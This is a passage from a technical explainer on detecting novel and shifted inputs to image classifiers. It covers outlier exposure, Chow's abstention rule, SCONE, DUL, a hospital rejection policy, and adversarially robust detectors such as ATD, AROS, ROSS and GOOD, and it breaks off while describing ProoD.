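"Uniform" means the same probability for every class, or 10% each if there are ten. The weight α sets how strongly training pushes the network towards that output. A foggy car may share features with the outliers, so training can lower the network's confidence in it too. Lower confidence doesn't necessarily change the label. A network that gives "car" 19% and each of nine other classes 9% still outputs "car", but a little noise can now change the label.

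In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of a standard network on CIFAR-10, one of them with outlier exposure. On images with covariate shift, outlier exposure lowered accuracy by over 10% across their test sets. In *The Best of Both Worlds*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024) varied the weight on the outlier term. Without the term, the network misclassified 9.55% of noisy photographs and had an FPR95 of 35.15%. The smallest weight they tried cut FPR95 to 8.36% but raised the error rate to 13.58%. A weight a thousand times larger reduced FPR95 only slightly more, to 5.60%, and raised the error rate to 18.53%. With a different training term, a very small weight improved detection without lowering accuracy, and only larger weights lowered it.

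Zhang, Feng and colleagues also derive a lower limit on the loss for shifted inputs:

loss on shifted inputs ≥ C − √(2 × (detection loss − log K)) − 2D

K is the number of classes, and C is a constant that depends on the data and the model type. The detection loss is smallest, at log K, when the network gives novel inputs a uniform output. Better detection training therefore shrinks the middle term and raises the limit. D measures how differently the model can behave on shifted inputs and on new classes. If D is large, the limit is too low to matter. The paper argues that D is limited because some new classes closely resemble known ones, but D depends on all new classes, including those that resemble nothing in the training data. The formula also concerns loss, which can rise without changing any predicted label. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence of the conflict than the theorem.

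Novelty scores computed from an already trained classifier avoid this harm. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) compared several methods that adjust a trained network's internal signals to improve its novelty score. On average, these methods did not change accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. A detector that uses these scores can still reject the foggy car, so the builder needs a way to decide when rejection is worthwhile.

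### Chow's rule

Chow's rule, from 1970, compares the penalty for an error with the penalty for abstaining. Suppose these are 1 and 0.2. The expected penalty for classifying an input equals the chance of error, so the system should classify only when that chance is below 0.2. It should label a scan if the most likely label has a 90% chance of being right, but leave the scan to a radiologist if the chance is 70%.

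Suppose that, of 1,000 scans, 700 have a 5% chance of being misclassified, 200 have a 15% chance and 100 have a 45% chance. If each error adds 1 to the loss and each rejection adds 0.2, classifying every scan gives an expected loss of 35 + 30 + 45 = 110. Chow's rule rejects only the hardest 100, which reduces the expected loss to 35 + 30 + 20 = 85. Rejecting the middle group as well would raise it to 95.

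Chow's rule requires the true probability of error, but a classifier only estimates it. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) shows that, under logarithmic loss, the best decision depends on how far the estimated class probabilities are from the true ones, which are unknown under shift. For example, let each error add 1 to the total loss and each abstention add 0.2. If a classifier is 95% confident about each of 100 foggy photographs but gets only 60 right, Chow's rule classifies them all for a loss of 40, when abstaining would have given a loss of 20. If the classifier is instead 70% confident but right 95% of the time, the rule rejects all 100 for a loss of 20, when classifying them would have given a loss of 5.

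New classes cause a more basic failure, because the classifier's probabilities assume that one of the known labels is correct. The chance of a correct answer is really:

(1 − chance of a new class) × chance the label is right if the class is known

If a scan has a 25% chance of showing an unknown disease, a label the classifier gives with 95% confidence has only a 0.75 × 0.95 = 71% chance of being right. The system should abstain, even though the classifier's confidence is well above the threshold for accepting a label.

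A builder can instead reject inputs that are far from the training data. *Flagging Batch Shift in Flow Cytometry using Jeffreys Divergence between Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) did this for a classifier that labels people from measurements of their individual cells. On a group measured with a different panel of markers, the classifier was 79% accurate. The distance threshold kept about 60% of the people the classifier had labelled correctly and 20% of those it had mislabelled. That implies an accuracy of about 92% among the people kept, but the threshold rejected nearly half the group. With the costs above, the average cost falls from 0.21 to about 0.14 per person. On a group measured at a different time, accuracy was 84%, but the same threshold rejected almost nobody, so nearly all the errors remained.

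### Reject only new classes, or anything unreliable?

One view is that a detector should reject only new classes, and that the classifier should learn to handle every other shift. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (Bai, Canal and colleagues, 2023) adopts this goal. The paper's ordinary CIFAR-10 network still classified 75.05% of noisy photographs correctly, so rejecting all of them would have discarded three correct answers for every error prevented. Some benchmarks, such as the "full-spectrum" tests used in *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection*, also count shifted images of known classes as familiar, so a detector scores lower if it rejects them.

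Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, argue that a system should also reject covariate shifts that make its predictions unreliable. A shift can hide or distort the evidence needed for a diagnosis without changing the diagnosis. They would reject such an image even when the classifier happens to be right, because one lucky guess is no reason for a doctor to trust the next answer. In their tests on photographs of skin lesions, purple ink marks lowered the classifier's accuracy by 20 percentage points and black ones by 9. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) takes a similar view and therefore tests detectors on covariate shifts.

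This argument has a clear basis in Chow's rule, which depends on the chance of error and not on the kind of shift. But the argument also requires a detector that can find the harmful cases, and a study by Anthony and colleagues casts doubt on that. They tested 40 detection methods and found that most were better at detecting marks that resembled the features the classifier had learned to use. With one widely used method, AUROC was 31.5% higher for red ink, which resembles a skin lesion, than for black ink.

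To check that colour was the cause, they recoloured calibration charts that appear in some of the photographs, and the gap remained for most methods. They also trained networks to recognise enlarged hearts in chest X-rays and then added small squares to the test images. Networks trained on unaltered X-rays, where the heart is bright, detected bright squares better than dark ones, and the reverse was true when the hearts in the training images had been artificially darkened.

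When the marks in the real skin images no longer resembled lesions, AUROC fell by an average of 7.1 points for methods that use the network's internal features and 1.5 points for methods based on its confidence. This is probably because many detectors measure distance in a way that gives less weight to features that vary a lot in the training data, and differences in colour fall largely along those features. Removing the five feature directions most sensitive to colour narrowed the gap for several methods. Training with random colour changes had mixed effects, and strong changes reduced ordinary accuracy by 5.5 points.

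The red-ink comparison is less certain than the general pattern, because only 22 images contained red ink alone, against 839 for black, whereas the calibration charts provide hundreds of images in similar and dissimilar colours. The results also use the best settings for each kind of mark, which a hospital could not choose in advance, and the red-ink advantage disappears with some settings. Across ink colours, the loss of accuracy was only weakly related to how well a detector noticed the ink (a correlation of 0.39, where 1 is a perfect match), so a high novelty score is a poor substitute for measuring how often the classifier is wrong.

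### Do common detectors measure novelty at all?

Li and colleagues object more broadly that confidence scores measure doubt about which known label to choose, and feature scores measure distance from the training data, but neither measures the chance that the input came from a different distribution.

A network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks told them apart with 95% accuracy, but when it was shown dogs, their features overlapped almost completely with those of cats. This is an example of feature collapse, and a feature-distance detector had an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing. Confidence can also be misleading. Classifiers have low confidence on some familiar photographs because they contain several objects and have more than one reasonable label. Fourteen networks trained on ImageNet were often highly confident about novel images, and confidence-based scores had an average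 FPR95 of over 60%.

The usual remedies helped less than expected:

- Adding an "anything else" class worked only for novel inputs similar to the examples used to train it. A network that learned this class from cups and skyscrapers recognised bottles and cans as novel, but not hamsters and mice, which were closer to the porcupines among its known classes.
- Measuring uncertainty about the network's own parameters became less useful as the training data grew. More data settles the parameters, but new classes can still appear.
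- Larger networks trained on more data did better, but slowly. Even with the largest, a simple classifier trained on the features of both familiar and novel images could not separate them fully, falling more than 5 points short of a perfect AUROC.

Li and colleagues call that last shortfall irreducible, which is too strong. Their test used a linear boundary on the network's final features, and a more flexible detector, or one that uses earlier layers, might do better. An imperfect measure can be useful when novel inputs are very different from known ones. In *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an uncertainty score separated handwritten digits from pictures of clothing with an AUROC of 97%, although the network still assigned very high confidence to its predictions for some of the clothing. The critique is most convincing for new classes that resemble known ones, such as an unfamiliar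 infection that looks like a familiar disease.

Li and colleagues recommend instead estimating the chance that an input comes from a different distribution. That chance depends on how common novel inputs are and what they look like, which the builder does not know. Data from the system's deployment can supply some of this information.

### SCONE: learning from unlabelled deployment data

SCONE, the method that Bai, Canal and colleagues propose, trains on labelled familiar images and a large unlabelled collection from deployment. The collection mixes familiar images, shifted images of known classes and images of new classes, and nobody has marked which is which. The method separates them using a quantity called energy:

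E(x) = −log(e^f₁(x) + … + e^f_K(x))

Each f is the network's raw score for one class. Scores of 10, 0 and 0 give an energy of about −10, while three scores of −3 give about +1.9. The detector treats positive energy as a sign of a new class.

An earlier method, WOODS, raises the energy of as many deployment images as possible above zero, while keeping at least 95% of familiar training images below zero and limiting the classification loss. This works if every unfamiliar image belongs to a new class. If the deployment images also include foggy cars, WOODS raises their energy above zero too and flattens their class scores. SCONE adds a margin by requiring the energy of familiar images to be below a negative number η, such as −10. To meet this, the network must raise its scores for familiar cars, which also raises them for foggy cars with similar features.

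For two classes, Bai, Canal and colleagues prove that this protects every shifted image if:

η < −log 2 − ½Lδ

Here δ is the greatest distance in feature space between a shifted image and its nearest familiar image of the same class, and L limits how fast the scores can change with distance. If L is 2 and δ is 3, the margin must be below about −3.7. The proof assumes that the network classifies every familiar image correctly and meets the margin for all of them. The proof does not cover shifts that move images far from their class.

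In the main experiment, the known classes came from CIFAR-10. Half of the deployment images were noisy images from these classes, and a tenth were photographs of house numbers, which served as the new class.

| Margin η | Accuracy on noisy images | Clean accuracy | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (WOODS) | 52.76% | 94.86% | 2.11% |
| −2 | 58.47% | 95.00% | 3.19% |
| −10 | 84.69% | 94.65% | 10.86% |
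| −20 | 84.57% | 94.81% | 19.04% |

A margin of −10 greatly improved accuracy on noisy images but let through about five times as many new-class images. SCONE did better on both measures than an ordinary network using the same energy score, which had 75.05% accuracy on noisy images and an FPR95 of 35.59%. The higher accuracy would change the decision under Chow's rule. If abstaining carries a penalty of 0.2 and an error a penalty of 1, it would be better to hand over all the noisy images than to classify them with the ordinary network, which gets 25% wrong, but better to classify them with SCONE, which gets 15% wrong.

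These results apply to shifts that have already appeared in deployment, because the unlabelled collection contained the same type of noise and the same kind of new class as the test. Zhang, Feng and colleagues later trained SCONE with one collection of outliers and tested it on others. Its accuracy on noisy CIFAR-10 images was 78.80%, compared with 87.35% for their ordinary network. In *Temp-SCONE*, Naiknaware, Singh and colleagues (2025) found that SCONE deteriorated as images changed over time. They added a penalty for sudden changes in confidence, which helped with gradual change, such as a century of school portraits. Both versions failed when the data switched abruptly from one dataset to another. They also point to AHA, a method that outperformed SCONE in earlier work, in which people label the images whose kind of shift is hardest to determine.

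### Decoupled Uncertainty Learning

Zhang, Feng and colleagues try to avoid the trade-off by basing the detector on a different quantity from the one that determines the label. Their method, Decoupled Uncertainty Learning (DUL), treats a network's outputs as the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which describes a range of possible class probabilities. Parameters of 18, 1 and 1 give average probabilities of 90%, 5% and 5%. Parameters of 180, 10 and 10 give the same averages but a much narrower range around them. The width of the range is called distributional uncertainty. A network can widen the range to indicate that an input is novel without changing its class probabilities.

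DUL starts from a trained classifier and minimises:

E_known[loss(f(x), y)] + E_outliers[λ × max(0, h₀ + m − h) + γ × KL(p, p₀)]

Here h₀ and h are the distributional uncertainty before and after the new training. The λ term penalises the network until h has risen by at least m on the outliers. The γ term penalises any difference between the new class probabilities p and the original ones p₀. (The paper applies a norm to the λ term, which this version leaves out.)

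The table compares DUL with other methods on CIFAR-10. Training used shrunken ImageNet photographs as outliers, and FPR95 is an average over six other datasets.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on noisy images | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, confidence score | 96.11% | 87.35% | 41.96% |
| Training for uniform outputs on outliers | 96.04% | 72.57% | 6.63% |
| SCONE | 95.96% | 78.80% | 7.02% |
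| DUL | 96.02% | 88.01% | 5.89% |

DUL lost almost no accuracy and detected novel images much better than the ordinary network. On CIFAR-100 it cut FPR95 from 74.63% to 12.49%, again without lowering accuracy on noisy images. The advantage was much smaller on 200 classes of ImageNet, where DUL's FPR95 was 49.14%, compared with 51.94% for an ordinary network using an energy score and no outlier training. The other methods also lost little accuracy there, so the conflict that DUL is meant to solve was almost absent.

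DUL needs a suitable collection of outliers. Li and colleagues found that ordinary outlier exposure did not improve detection of handwritten digits, probably because the digits look so different from the photographs used as outliers. DUL may have the same weakness. It also leaves the classifier as confident as before about new classes, so the system is safe only if it checks the detector before using the label.

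Both papers calculate accuracy on noisy images as if the system classified all of them. In practice, the detector would reject some first. If it accepted only 70% of noisy images, the system could correctly classify at most 70% of them, however good its classifier. Anyone choosing between these methods should therefore measure, for each kind of shift, what share of images the whole system classifies correctly, classifies wrongly and rejects.

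### Writing a policy for each kind of shift

A single novelty score is not enough to decide which unfamiliar inputs to classify and which to reject. In *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026) prove that, for almost any single score, very different distributions can produce exactly the same pattern of scores. The proof shows only that such distributions exist, but they found the same problem in experiments with real images. Standard detectors could detect that an image was novel, but their scores for noise, flipped images and new classes overlapped heavily. The researchers' method, DISC, adds noise to an input, removes it in steps with a diffusion model, and records several measures of mismatch along the way. It detected novel inputs about as well as the best existing methods or better, and could also identify the kind of shift.

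Other information can be simpler and more reliable. A scan's file usually records which machine produced it, so the hospital does not need a detector to recognise a new scanner. Ink marks, by contrast, have to be found in the image itself. With these tools, the hospital can write its policy as follows:

1. List the kinds of shift it expects and how the system will recognise each one.
2. Agree with the radiologists on the cost of an error relative to the cost of abstaining.
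3. Label a sample of each kind and measure the classifier's error rate, allowing for the uncertainty of a small sample.
4. Classify if the error rate is clearly below the cost ratio, and abstain otherwise. Escalate if the case could affect other patients or the system itself, which means alerting the people responsible for the system as well as a radiologist.
5. Choose a default for unfamiliar inputs that fit none of the descriptions.

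With an abstaining cost of 0.2 and invented error rates, the result might be:

| Kind of shift | How the system recognises it | Evidence | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| New scanner | Machine name in the file | 24 errors in 200 scans | Classify |
| Marks over the lung | Separate image check | 29 errors in 100 scans | Abstain |
| Scan too blurred to read | Image-quality check | Radiologists cannot read it either | Abstain and repeat the scan |
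| Possible new disease | Novelty detector, then a radiologist | No known label is correct | Escalate |
| Suspected tampering | File checks or an attack detector | The attacker can change the error rate | Escalate |
| Anything else unfamiliar | Novelty detector | None | Abstain |

The classifier made errors on 12% of a sample of 200 scans from the new scanner, so its true error rate is plausibly between about 8% and 17%. That whole range is below 20%, so the hospital can let the classifier label these scans. If the hospital had found 3 errors in only 25 scans, the measured rate would still be 12%, but the range would extend to about 30%, and the scans should go to a radiologist until the hospital has labelled more of them.

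## Detecting novel inputs when someone may be manipulating them

The hospital's policy depends on detectors to catch new diseases and tampering. But a detector computes a scan's novelty score from its pixels, so anyone who can alter the scan can also alter the score. A small change can make an unknown infection look familiar, or make an ordinary scan set off an alarm.

### Four common novelty scores

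Many detectors reuse a trained classifier. The table gives four standard scores, written so that a higher value means a more novel input.

| Score | Formula |
|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 1 − max over k of p_k, where p_k = e^f_k / (e^f₁ + … + e^f_K) |
| Energy | −log(e^f₁ + … + e^f_K) |
| Mahalanobis distance | min over k of (z − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_k) |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | length of (z − z_m) |

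f_k is the raw score for class k, one of K classes. The vector z holds the input's features, usually from the last layer before the output. μ_k is the average feature vector of class k in the training data, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how much the features vary within classes and how they vary together. z_m is the m-th closest feature vector to z in the training data.

Class probabilities depend only on the differences between raw scores. Raw scores of 2, 0 and 0 give a highest probability of 79%, and so do scores of 10, 8 and 8. Energy also depends on the size of the scores. It is −2.2 in the first case and −10.2 in the second, so an energy detector treats the first input as more novel.

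Mahalanobis distance gives less weight to features that vary a lot in the training data. Suppose two uncorrelated features have variances of 4 and 0.25. A scan that differs from its class average by 2 in only the first feature has a squared distance of 2²/4 = 1, while the same difference in only the second gives 2²/0.25 = 16. Nearest-neighbour distance doesn't adjust for variance or assume a shape for each class, but the system has to store the training features and search them for every input.

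### Choosing a score for a robust classifier

In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested how a classifier's training affects detectors of novel inputs. They ran 21 detectors on each of 56 versions of ResNet-50, a widely used image network, all trained on ImageNet but by different methods. The eight novel datasets ranged from similar-looking photographs to handwritten digits. Nobody manipulated the images in these tests.

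Average detection of novel inputs improved with classification accuracy up to the standard model's 76.19%, then declined slightly as newer training methods raised accuracy further. Most of the models below the standard model's accuracy were adversarially trained. Adversarial training lowers accuracy and shrinks the gaps between class scores, so a builder who gives up clean accuracy for robustness can expect to lose some detection as well. The correlation between accuracy and detection was weak, at 0.38 up to the standard model's accuracy and −0.08 above it.

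The combination of model and detector explained 21% of the variation in AUROC, far more than either the model or the detector alone. A detector's rank on an ordinary network therefore poorly predicts its rank on a robust one. Some of the best detectors for the standard ResNet-50 clip or rescale unusually large features, and other training methods change which features are large. For models trained in unusual ways, Krumpl and colleagues recommend scores based on distances or feature statistics.

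Robust models also misclassify familiar images more often, which particularly harms detectors based on confidence. Averaged over all the models, the highest-probability score had an AUROC of 90.72% when separating novel images from correctly classified familiar ones, but only 67.70% when separating them from misclassified ones. Nearest-neighbour distance fell less, from 89.13% to 83.96%. GRAM, a detector that compares relationships between features at several layers, scored about 89.7% in both comparisons.

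The overall AUROC is the average of the two figures, weighted by how many familiar images fall in each group. If both figures stayed the same for a model with 55% accuracy instead of 76%, the overall AUROC would fall from 85.2% to 80.4% for the highest-probability score, but only from 87.9% to 86.8% for nearest-neighbour distance. A distance or feature-statistics score is therefore the better starting point for a robust classifier. The builder should still test several scores on the actual model, both with and without attacks.

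### Attacks in both directions

An attacker may want a novel input to look familiar, for example to get an invented scan past an automated insurance check. Or the attacker may want familiar inputs to look novel, which could bury the radiologists in needless reviews. The search used in adversarial training serves both purposes once it follows the novelty score instead of the loss. Each step is:

next input = current input + α × sign(s × slope of the novelty score)

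Here α is the step size, and s is +1 to raise the score of a familiar input or −1 to lower the score of a novel one.

Attacking both groups of images at once lowers the AUROC much more than attacking one. In the earlier example, the three ordinary scans scored 1, 2 and 4 and the two infected ones scored 3 and 5, for an AUROC of 83%. If an attacker can lower the infected scans' scores by 1.6, to 1.4 and 3.4, the AUROC drops to 50%. If the attacker also raises the ordinary scans' scores by 1.6, it drops to 17%. An AUROC of zero means that the detector rates every novel input as more familiar than any of the familiar ones.

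In *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings*, Mirzaei and Mathis (2024) attacked both familiar images from CIFAR-10 and novel ones from CIFAR-100, which contains similar photographs of other things. The attacks used up to 1,000 steps and changed each pixel by at most 8/255. Scoring images by an ordinary classifier's highest class probability gave an AUROC of 87.9% on untouched images and 0.0% under attack. With an adversarially trained classifier, the figures were 79.3% and 16.0%. Mahalanobis distance did a little better on the adversarially trained classifier, at 81.4% and 25.6%.

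Adversarial training leaves this gap because it protects the predicted label but does little to protect the novelty score. An attack that lowers confidence in the correct label from 99% to 55% causes no classification error, but it can push the image's novelty score over the detector's threshold. Ordinary adversarial training also includes no novel images, so the network doesn't learn to keep its confidence low when someone manipulates them.

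Testing a detector therefore requires attacking its novelty score. *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2022) reports results for OSAD, a defence that its developers had tested by attacking the classifier. OSAD's AUROC was 81.3% under that kind of attack but fell to 54.4% under an attack on the novelty score.

### Adversarial training with outliers

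The most direct remedy is to include manipulated outliers in training. ALOE, a method that Chen, Li and colleagues introduced in 2020, combines adversarial training with outlier exposure. It minimises:

E_known[max over d of loss(f(x + d), y)] + λ × E_outliers[max over d of loss(f(x + d), uniform)]

This is the outlier-exposure formula with an attack added to each term, so the network must stay uncertain about outliers even when someone tries to raise its confidence. Several later methods change which outliers the network sees:

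- ATOM selects the outliers that are most informative for the current model instead of drawing them at random. It is designed to withstand attacks on novel images only.
- ATD, from Azizmalayeri and colleagues, trains a separate network to tell familiar features from novel ones, using features from an adversarially trained classifier. It learns from attacked familiar images, attacked real outliers and artificial features from a generator that tries to fool it.
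- RODEO uses CLIP, a model that links images to text, and a diffusion model to create varied outliers that resemble the familiar images in style and content.

The table shows AUROC for detectors trained on CIFAR-10, with attacks of up to 8/255. The first four columns of figures come from Azizmalayeri and colleagues and are averages over eight novel datasets. The last two come from Mirzaei and Mathis and use CIFAR-100 as the novel data.

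| Method | Clean | Familiar attacked | Novel attacked | Both attacked | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATOM | 98.3% | 15.6% | 44.7% | 6.7% | 94.2% | 1.6% |
| ALOE | 84.3% | 66.4% | 53.8% | 28.7% | 78.8% | 16.1% |
| ATD | 94.3% | 83.7% | 86.2% | 69.3% | 82.0% | 37.1% |
| RODEO | – | – | – | – | 75.6% | 37.8% |

ATOM has the best clean detection and the worst results under attack. Even against attacks on novel images, which it is meant to resist, it does worse than guessing at this limit. ALOE resists attacks somewhat better, but its clean detection is more than ten points lower. ATD is much more robust, and its clean detection is only four points below ATOM's on the eight-dataset average.

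ATD looks far weaker against CIFAR-100, partly because the task is harder. The eight-dataset average includes handwritten digits and photographs of single household objects, which look very different from CIFAR-10 images. Mirzaei and Mathis also used a stronger attack, with more steps and more random starting points. Claims of robustness depend just as much on how large a change the attack can make, and ALOE's original evaluation allowed changes of only 1/255.

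Training outliers help most when they lie close to the familiar data, as a one-dimensional example from Mirzaei and Mathis shows. Suppose familiar inputs have values up to 0.9, novel ones start at 1.1, and an attacker can move any input by 0.1. Only a threshold of exactly 1.0 separates the two groups under attack. If the training outliers start at 1.5, adversarial training can produce any threshold from 1.0 to 1.4. With a threshold of 1.4, an attacker can get every novel input between 1.1 and 1.5 accepted as familiar, and those below 1.4 are accepted even without an attack. If the training outliers start at 1.1, adversarial training can produce only the correct threshold of 1.0.

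Training a detector to resist attacks on familiar inputs can also make it more vulnerable to attacks on novel ones, and vice versa. In a two-dimensional test, Azizmalayeri and colleagues found that attacking familiar points during training widened the region the detector accepted, while attacking outliers narrowed it. A wider region reduces false alarms on familiar inputs but makes the detector more likely to miss novel ones.

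### AROS: pulling features towards stable points

AROS, the method that Mirzaei and Mathis propose, needs no outlier images. It has four steps:

1. Train a classifier adversarially on the familiar images and keep the part that computes features, called the encoder.
2. Fit a bell-shaped distribution to the features of each class, and draw artificial "novel" features from its least likely regions.
3. Train an extra layer that moves familiar and artificial features towards separate resting points.
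4. Train a final layer to estimate the probability that an input is novel. A constraint on its weights keeps the two groups well apart.

The extra layer is a neural ordinary differential equation (neural ODE). It learns a rule for how fast the features z change, dz/dt = h(z), and computes its output by following that rule for a fixed time rather than in one step. A resting point is stable if features that start near it move towards it.

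Suppose the layer changes a single number z by the rule dz/dt = z − z³, which has stable resting points at +1 for familiar inputs and −1 for novel ones. After 5 units of time, the duration AROS uses, starting values of 0.6 and 0.4 both end at 1.000 to three decimal places, so an attack that moved the start from 0.6 to 0.4 would have almost no effect. But starting values of 0.1 and −0.1 end at 0.998 and −0.998. The layer removes changes that keep z on the correct side of zero and magnifies changes that cross it.

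AROS adds penalties during training that favour rules with this kind of stability. The underlying theorems apply only close to a resting point, and the penalties encourage the theorems' conditions but do not ensure that they hold for new images. AROS therefore has no guarantee for any particular input.

With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and CIFAR-100 as the novel data, AROS had an AUROC of 88.2% on clean images and 80.1% under attack, compared with RODEO's 37.8% under attack. Averaged over 15 pairs of familiar and novel datasets, AROS scored 82.0% on clean images and 74.0% under attack. It compared less well with RODEO when the novel images were very different from the familiar ones. When the novel data were photographs of scenes from the LSUN dataset and the familiar data were again CIFAR-10, RODEO scored higher both on clean images (99.0% against 90.6%) and under attack (85.1% against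 82.4%).

How much detection performance AROS loses on unmanipulated inputs depends on the comparison. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and CIFAR-100 as the novel data, it roughly matched using an ordinary classifier's highest class probability as the score. With LSUN scenes as the novel data, it was 8.5 points behind ATOM, and the gap grew to 22 points when CIFAR-100 was the familiar data. Training on a single workstation graphics card took about 30 hours for CIFAR-10 and 430 for ImageNet.

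### Is AROS robust, or only hard to attack?

The layer that protects AROS could also make the attacks used to test it less reliable. In the one-number example, when the start is 0.6, changing it by 0.1 changes the end by only about 0.00002. The attack uses only the sign of the slope, so a small slope becomes a problem only when it is as small as the rounding errors in the calculation. The sign is then unreliable, and the attack may miss a damaging change that exists within the limit, making the detector appear robust. Researchers call this gradient masking or obfuscated gradients.

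Earlier defences built on neural ODEs have had this problem. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized Neural ODEs Might be from Obfuscated Gradients*, studied one that seemed robust even without adversarial training. They traced much of this apparent robustness to the numerical solver's adaptive step size, which interfered with the gradients that standard attacks rely on. An attack that needs no gradients still worked.

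Some of Mirzaei and Mathis's results are evidence against gradient masking in AROS. AutoAttack, whose standard version includes an attack that needs no gradients, lowered the AUROC only a little further, to 78.9%, and a variant that adapts to the model lowered it to 76.4%. They then doubled the perturbation limit to 16/255 and compared direct attacks with images made to fool other models. Such images often do more damage than direct attacks when gradients are badly masked, but here they left the AUROC above 82%, while the direct attack lowered it to 70.3%.

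Other results are harder to explain. When Mirzaei and Mathis trained the added layers with an ordinary loss instead of the stability loss, the AUROC under attack fell by more than 62 points to 17.6%. AROS trains these layers after the encoder, so an attacker can produce the same features in either case. A better way of reading the features could make the detector harder to fool, but the difference is very large. AROS also scored 56.7% under attack with an encoder that had no adversarial training, while the other detectors they tried on an ordinary classifier scored 4.3% or less on the same task.

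A feature-matching attack would help settle the question. The attacker picks a familiar image and alters a novel one until the encoder gives both nearly the same features. This requires gradients through the encoder only, so the neural ODE cannot obscure them. If the features match exactly, the later layers must give both images the same score. AROS would pass this test only if the encoder keeps familiar and novel images apart under attack. Mirzaei and Mathis ran the published attacks on their own method, so an independent team's results would be especially informative.

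The comparison of AROS with earlier methods also needs some caution. For ALOE, the clean and attacked results on LSUN and another set of scene photographs are the same whether it was trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. The same is true of ATD. Different training data is very unlikely to produce eight exact matches, so some figures were probably copied by mistake. This does not affect the results for AROS itself, but it makes the size of its lead less certain.

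### ROSS: measuring a score on noisy copies

In *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026) present ROSS, a method that needs no retraining. It adds random noise to 25 copies of an input and computes an existing detection score for each. It takes the median score, S_med, and the median distance of the scores from it, σ_med, which measures how unstable the score is. They found that scores for novel inputs usually varied more than scores for familiar ones.

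In their formula, a higher score means a more familiar input:

score = min(T, S_med) + max(0, S_med − T) × (1 + λ/σ_med)

T is set so that 95% of familiar validation images have a median above it. Inputs with a median below T get no bonus for stability, because some very unusual inputs receive scores that are low but steady. If T is 2, λ is 0.05 and the median is 3, an instability of 0.05 gives a final score of 2 + 1 × (1 + 1) = 4, while an instability of 0.5 gives 3.1. If the median is 1.5, the final score is 1.5 regardless of the instability.

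More noise makes the detector harder to attack but hides the details that distinguish familiar images from novel ones. The table shows AUROC for ROSS using a score based on class probabilities, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and results averaged over six novel datasets.

| Noise level | Clean | Novel made to look familiar, 8/255 | Familiar made to look novel, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 91.15% | 18.94% | 44.82% |
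| 0.05 | 89.55% | 43.85% | 54.90% |
| 0.1 | 84.72% | 54.32% | 56.85% |
| 0.25 | 58.84% | 50.46% | 55.80% |

At the recommended noise level of 0.1, the system's clean detection is 6.4 points lower than at the lowest noise level, and its detection under strong attack is only slightly better than guessing. With a different base score, which estimates how close an input is to the classifier's decision boundaries, ROSS reached an AUROC of about 59% whether the attack targeted novel or familiar images. Without ROSS, the AUROC for that base score fell to 17.86% when novel images were attacked. When the attack limit was halved, ROSS with this score kept an AUROC of about 74%. These tests attacked one group of images at a time, so they are easier than the AROS tests, which attacked both groups.

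ROSS adds little running time because the noisy copies can go through the network together. In a test on a graphics card, the time per image rose from 9.6 to 11.4 milliseconds. ROSS also avoids a weakness of PRO, an earlier method that changes each input to lower its score before judging it. With the decision-boundary score, PRO had an AUROC of 54.11% when the attack targeted familiar images but only 19.62% when it targeted novel ones.

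The main tests attacked the base score, although an attacker who knew about ROSS would target the final score. Stoica and colleagues also ran a smaller test that attacked the final score directly, with five noisy copies and a limit of 4/255. This attack was weaker, leaving the AUROC about 3 points higher than the attack on the base score did. They argue that attacking the base score gives a more precise direction at low noise, because the direct attack averages over random copies.

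That may be true of the attack they ran, but the best attack on the final score cannot be weaker than one on the base score, because it could start from the images the base-score attack produced and keep only changes that do more harm. The weak result therefore shows that the direct search worked poorly, and the published figures are upper limits on ROSS's robustness.

In principle, taking the median over random noise guarantees a limit on how far an attack can move the score. *Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Curry and colleagues, 2020) showed how to calculate that limit. The total size of an attack is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. If it equals the noise level, the attack can raise the median no higher than the 84th percentile of the scores for noisy copies of the original. But with pixel values between 0 and 1, changing each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10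 image by 8/255 gives a total size of about 1.74. This is more than 17 times the recommended noise level, which makes the guarantee useless.

### Certified detectors

A certified detector has a proven limit on how much any attack within the threat model can change its score. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) obtains such a limit with a method called GOOD, which replaces each pixel with the range of values an attacker could give it and passes these ranges through the network. Suppose one unit computes 2a − b, where a lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3. Its output must lie between 2 × 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.5 and 2 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 1.1. Repeating this for every layer gives an upper limit on the network's confidence, and GOOD trains the network to keep that limit low for outliers.

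The limits are valid but can be loose. If a value a has a range 0.2 wide and a unit computes a − a, the true answer is always zero, but the range calculation treats the two copies of a as independent and gives −0.2 to 0.2. Such errors build up over many layers, so training has to restrict the network to keep the ranges narrow. This tends to lower both classification accuracy and detection of unmanipulated outliers. One version of GOOD recovers some of the loss by requiring the guarantee for only a share of the outliers.

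ProoD, which the same three researchers introduced in 2022, limits the cost by splitting the work between two networks. A certified network estimates the probability q that an input is familiar, and an ordinary classifier gives class probabilities p_k. ProoD combines them:

final probability of class k = q × p_k + (1 − q)/K

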